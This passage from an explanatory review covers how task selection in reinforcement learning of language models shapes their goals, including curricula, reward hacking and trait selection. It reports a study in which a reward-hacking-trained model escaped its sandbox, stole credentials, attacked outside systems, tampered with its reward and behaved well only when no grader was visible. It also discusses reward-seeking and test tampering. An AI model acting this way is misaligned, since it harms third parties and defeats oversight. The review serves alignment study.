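Here σ measures how much the rewards in the group vary. The update makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, μ is 0.125, so the correct answer is 0.875 above average and each wrong one is 0.125 below. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update.

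The simplest remedy is to drop questions whose answers all got the same reward. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the training recipe DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025) among the methods that filter or reweight a fixed pool of questions to address this problem.

One can also rank the remaining questions. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, do this by learnability, p(1 − p), which several of the adaptive curricula for mazes and robots also used. Their usual settings give this procedure:

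```
at each training step:
    draw four times as many questions as the batch needs
    let the model answer each one eight times
    keep the quarter with the highest learnability
    update the model on those questions
```

They support the choice with a mathematical argument. A small policy-gradient step improves the average reward by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, that squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the network. A question with low learnability therefore can't improve the average much in one step. The argument gives only an upper limit, so a question with high learnability may still teach the model little. It also doesn't hold for standard GRPO, because dividing by σ removes the dependence on p(1 − p).

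Foster and colleagues added the selection step to three algorithms. The table includes VinePPO, a version of PPO that estimates future reward by sampling extra answers. The speed-up is how many times fewer training steps the model needed with selection to match the best test accuracy reached without it.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Speed-up in steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
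| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 1.9 | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed problems) | 1.5 | 35.5% → 37.1% |

Sampling the extra answers lengthened a PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps is about a twofold reduction in time. VinePPO already samples so many answers that its steps became only 2.5% longer. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the gains in accuracy were modest.

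Foster and colleagues also found that learnable questions become harder to find as training goes on. When they used VinePPO on GSM8K, the model got close to 95% of the training questions right, and they had to draw eight times as many questions as they needed instead of four times as many.

### Generating tasks at the right difficulty

A generator can supply new questions when a fixed pool runs out. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments that use programs to generate problems and check answers, each adjusting its difficulty to the model during training. Training on all of them raised a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, using more than three times as much computation. The two training runs differed in their tasks as well as in how difficulty was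 set, so the larger gain can't be attributed to adaptive difficulty alone.

Faro and colleagues came closer to the methods used in mazes. In their number puzzle Countdown, the model has to combine some given numbers into a target. The generator's settings fix how many numbers there are, how large they and the target can be, and which operations are allowed. Each combination of settings defines a small distribution of puzzles, and the algorithm keeps a buffer of these combinations:

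```
fill a buffer with settings spread over the generator's whole range
repeat:
    draw settings from the buffer, favouring high regret
        and settings that have not come up for a while
    replace some of them with random new settings
    slightly change some of the others
    generate problems and let the model answer each several times
    update the model, the regret scores and the buffer
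```

The method is much like ACCEL, which edits mazes with high regret, and Faro and colleagues cite that line of work. So researchers have tried regret-based selection on language models, though with a substitute for regret. If the model solves a problem in s of n attempts, the problem's score is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[s \ge 1] - \frac{s}{n}$$

The first term is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The score of a setting is the average over its recent problems. Computing the score requires no additional attempts, because GRPO already makes several attempts at each problem.

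Faro and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, maths and graph problems with three families of models. It did better than training on a fixed pool, domain randomisation and adaptive sampling. The difference was largest in long runs, where the other methods stopped improving. On one task, DICE, its final score was 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a comparison method. Tests with parts of the method removed suggested that much of its advantage came from changing promising settings.

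### Tasks the model always gets wrong

All of these methods aim to raise accuracy quickly, and the studies measured accuracy rather than the goals the models pursue. The methods could still correct a wrong goal as a side effect if they selected the tasks that expose it. The airline agent is an example of how this can fail. The table gives invented results for an agent that nearly always cancels when asked, and treats the success rate over eight attempts as the agent's exact success rate.

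| Task | Correct attempts out of 8 | Learnability | Faro and colleagues' score | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled customer, simple booking | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entitled customer, complicated booking | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Customer not entitled, agent refuses once | 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Customer not entitled, agent always cancels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken task that nobody can pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

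In the fourth row, the agent follows the proxy every time. Both scores are 0, as they are for the broken task, so a filter would drop both tasks. If the agent correctly refuses just once, Faro and colleagues' score ranks the task highest, while learnability still ranks it below the complicated booking.

The result therefore depends on whether the agent ever refuses by chance. If it refuses in 2% of attempts, a set of eight attempts contains no refusal about 85% of the time, and the average score is 0.13. With 64 attempts per task, the average rises to 0.71, much closer to the true regret of 0.98. More attempts would also give the algorithm correct refusals to reinforce.

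Dropping a task with no successes loses nothing in that step, since GRPO can't learn from it anyway, but the model loses the chance to learn from the task later if it never returns. Foster and colleagues draw fresh candidates at every step, so a dropped question can come up again. Faro and colleagues also revisit old settings, but they make the fewest changes to settings solved less than 5% of the time. This avoids filling the buffer with impossible problems, but it also makes the algorithm slower to look for an easier version of a task where the proxy always wins.

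Developers can filter out tasks even earlier, while assembling the training set. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often let a model propose tasks and keep only those it solves immediately. This removes many tasks that combine several rules, because the model is less likely to solve them immediately.

GRADUS instead starts from the rules of the environment. A language model lists each action with the conditions that lead to different outcomes, such as a refund for one booking and a refusal for another. The algorithm records the outcomes covered so far and requests tasks that cover the missing ones. If a task fails its check, the system tries to work out whether the task or the proposed solution is at fault, then repairs the faulty one.

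This increases the share of rare cases without waiting for an agent to fail in them. An outcome such as "refuse, because this fare doesn't allow cancellation" gets its own tasks even if no customer in an ordinary sample would trigger it. But the method can only cover distinctions that appear in the rules or the software, and a proxy may depend on one that appears in neither.

With GRADUS, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 59% to 89% on a set of customer-service tasks and from 47% to 83% on tasks for an in-car assistant. Much of the improvement came from training on example solutions, after which the model averaged 80% across both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 86%. Ping and colleagues also compared GRADUS with three other ways of generating tasks, using a smaller student model and keeping the proposing model and the amount of data the same. The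 student's average success rate was 76% with GRADUS and 45%, 51% and 59% with the other three.

### Better on the training tasks, useless on the others

Theorem 1 used a policy that could behave differently in every level. Such a policy is more plausible for a language model than it may have seemed for a mouse, because a prompt often makes the kind of task obvious. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that behave differently depending on the kind of task (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*).

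In one experiment, a small model was trained to respond in two ways to multiple-choice science questions, each with a label, A or B, in front of it. As "Alice", it answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. As "Bob", it did the opposite. After training on 1,500 examples, the model gave its name as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise, whichever label it saw.

The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, and it became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to 0% under label B, although the questions were identical. Training under label B had the opposite effect. The result held for models from other developers, for one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

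The failure came from leaving out the tasks that would have penalised Alice. The model could still answer the questions. Its accuracy before this training was about 65%, and the questions had not changed. The reward for correct answers under label A was also right, so the experiment is evidence about missing distinguishing cases, not faulty graders.

Barzdukas and colleagues also made a version with six types of task, in which the model contained a policy for each of the 20 ways to choose three types. Training on any three types selected the policy that answers those three and refuses the rest. In a third version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Regularly adding recent tasks to the training mix might therefore keep a model good at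 everything it has been trained on without preparing it for later tasks.

A short calculation shows why pretraining matters here. Give each policy i a weight w_i, its probability of producing the response, and let r_i be its average reward in training. If training adjusts only the weights, by gradient ascent, then for two policies that both earn the highest possible average r\*,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar R)$$

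where R̄ is the current average reward of the whole mixture. As long as some weaker policy remains, r\* − R̄ is positive, so the more common of the two gains on the other. Suppose one policy follows the airline's rules, another cancels whenever asked, and every customer in training is entitled to cancel. The reward is the same for both, but training still increases the relative weight of whichever was more common at the start.

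The formula assumes that the policies stay fixed. Real training can change them or create new ones, and ordinary pretraining doesn't produce an Alice and a Bob whose behaviour is so neatly opposed. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that this kind of failure can happen, and don't expect them to look much like natural failures.

### Training on tasks with faulty graders

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the other cause of misbehaviour. They trained a large model on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training known to be vulnerable to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

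The model learned to cheat, and it misbehaved more seriously in later tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

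The model appeared aligned when no grader was evident or when misconduct could not earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. They warn that this model's problem would be very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. A test set without visible graders would contain almost none of the situations in which the model misbehaves.

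Their results concern faulty rewards, since cheating scored well on the reward as written. They call reward hacking a plausible cause of recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems. Comparing the model with its starting checkpoint supports this, but doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of so much additional reinforcement learning. A model trained for as long on sound tasks would be a closer comparison.

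Adaptive selection could make this problem worse. For example, a programming task might have a broken test that no honest solution passes. While the model works honestly, it fails every attempt and the filter drops the task. If the model then finds a way to tamper with the test and does so in two of eight attempts, the task's learnability is 0.19 and its score under Faro and colleagues' formula is 0.75. The filter would start selecting the task once the model had begun to cheat on it. I know of no measurement of this effect, but it follows from the two formulas.

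The confinement of cheating to graded settings is surprising, because narrow training sometimes has much broader effects. In a September 2026 commentary, Astral Codex Ten contrasts it with emergent misalignment, which Owain Evans and co-authors reported in 2025 after a model they trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The commentary tentatively suggests that a model may treat cheating a grader as part of an exercise, and so not change how it behaves elsewhere. It also reports a suggestion by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, that the type of grader matters. A model can hack an automated check but can only flatter a grader that applies loose criteria, and it may treat people like the looser grader.

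### When the proxy is the grade itself

OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Like the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe, such a model can earn the best possible reward on every training task, leaving no regret for a search to find.

*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which training on a broader mix of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it is rare at the start. One possible reason is that a habit such as cancelling on request earns reward only in some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all of them. This is a hypothesis from a simple model, not a finding about real training runs.

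Direct evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for misalignment, developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They apply the test to checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning to see whose preferences the model follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model and how it was trained.

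### A small share of tasks about desired traits

Developers can also add tasks that reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of such data into OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. The tasks were realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, the model might have to admit uncertainty rather than overstate a scientific conclusion.

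Compared with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, the model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, honesty and reward hacking. It still improved on tests unrelated to health when all the added conversations were about health, and on health tests when the conversations excluded health and science.

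The conversations often test traits in difficult situations, so they resemble the few levels with displaced coins that corrected agents in CoinRun. In many easy conversations, the honest answer also pleases the user, but in difficult ones it may not. But the improvement extended well beyond the training tasks, which suggests that the model had already learned some general notion of good conduct in pretraining. A CoinRun agent has no comparable prior knowledge.

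The experiment doesn't test adaptive selection, because the researchers chose the share and content of the added data. It also doesn't show how small the share could be. OpenAI evaluated its own method, and many of the benchmarks measure related things, so the 44 improvements are not independent confirmations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the model was harder to push into bad behaviour, whether by prompts or by further training on harmful medical advice. The evidence on further training is weaker because the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. The benefit may therefore come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

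### Which traits a mix of tasks selects

Researchers have recently begun to measure how a trait spreads when the reward doesn't mention it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this process. In its simplest form, the equation says that the average of a trait z changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

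where w is the factor by which selection multiplies each individual, or here each possible response. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely.

Suppose half of a model's responses sound very confident. Confident responses are correct 60% of the time and the others 40%. One update multiplies the probability of correct responses by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. The share of confident responses then becomes

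$$0.5 \times (0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8) = 0.52$$

The share of confident responses has risen by two percentage points, although the grader scored only correctness. On a different set of tasks, where confident responses are correct 40% of the time and the others 60%, the same update would lower the share to 48%. Training on an equal mix of the two sets would leave it unchanged. A filter that removed most of the second set from this mix would therefore make the model more confident, whatever its designers intended.

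Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely followed the changes they measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It divides the change in a trait's frequency among the training pressures that cause it, and the team checked it across several training pipelines. It is intended to help developers find and change the pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

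Such measurements apply to both causes of misbehaviour: a trait can spread because a faulty grader rewards it, or because it happens to accompany correct answers in the tasks included in training. For the airline agent, a developer could track how often it cancels without checking the rules, and see which tasks increase that rate. The developer must first think to measure this, and needs some responses in which the agent does check the rules, because a trait that every response shares has no covariance with anything.
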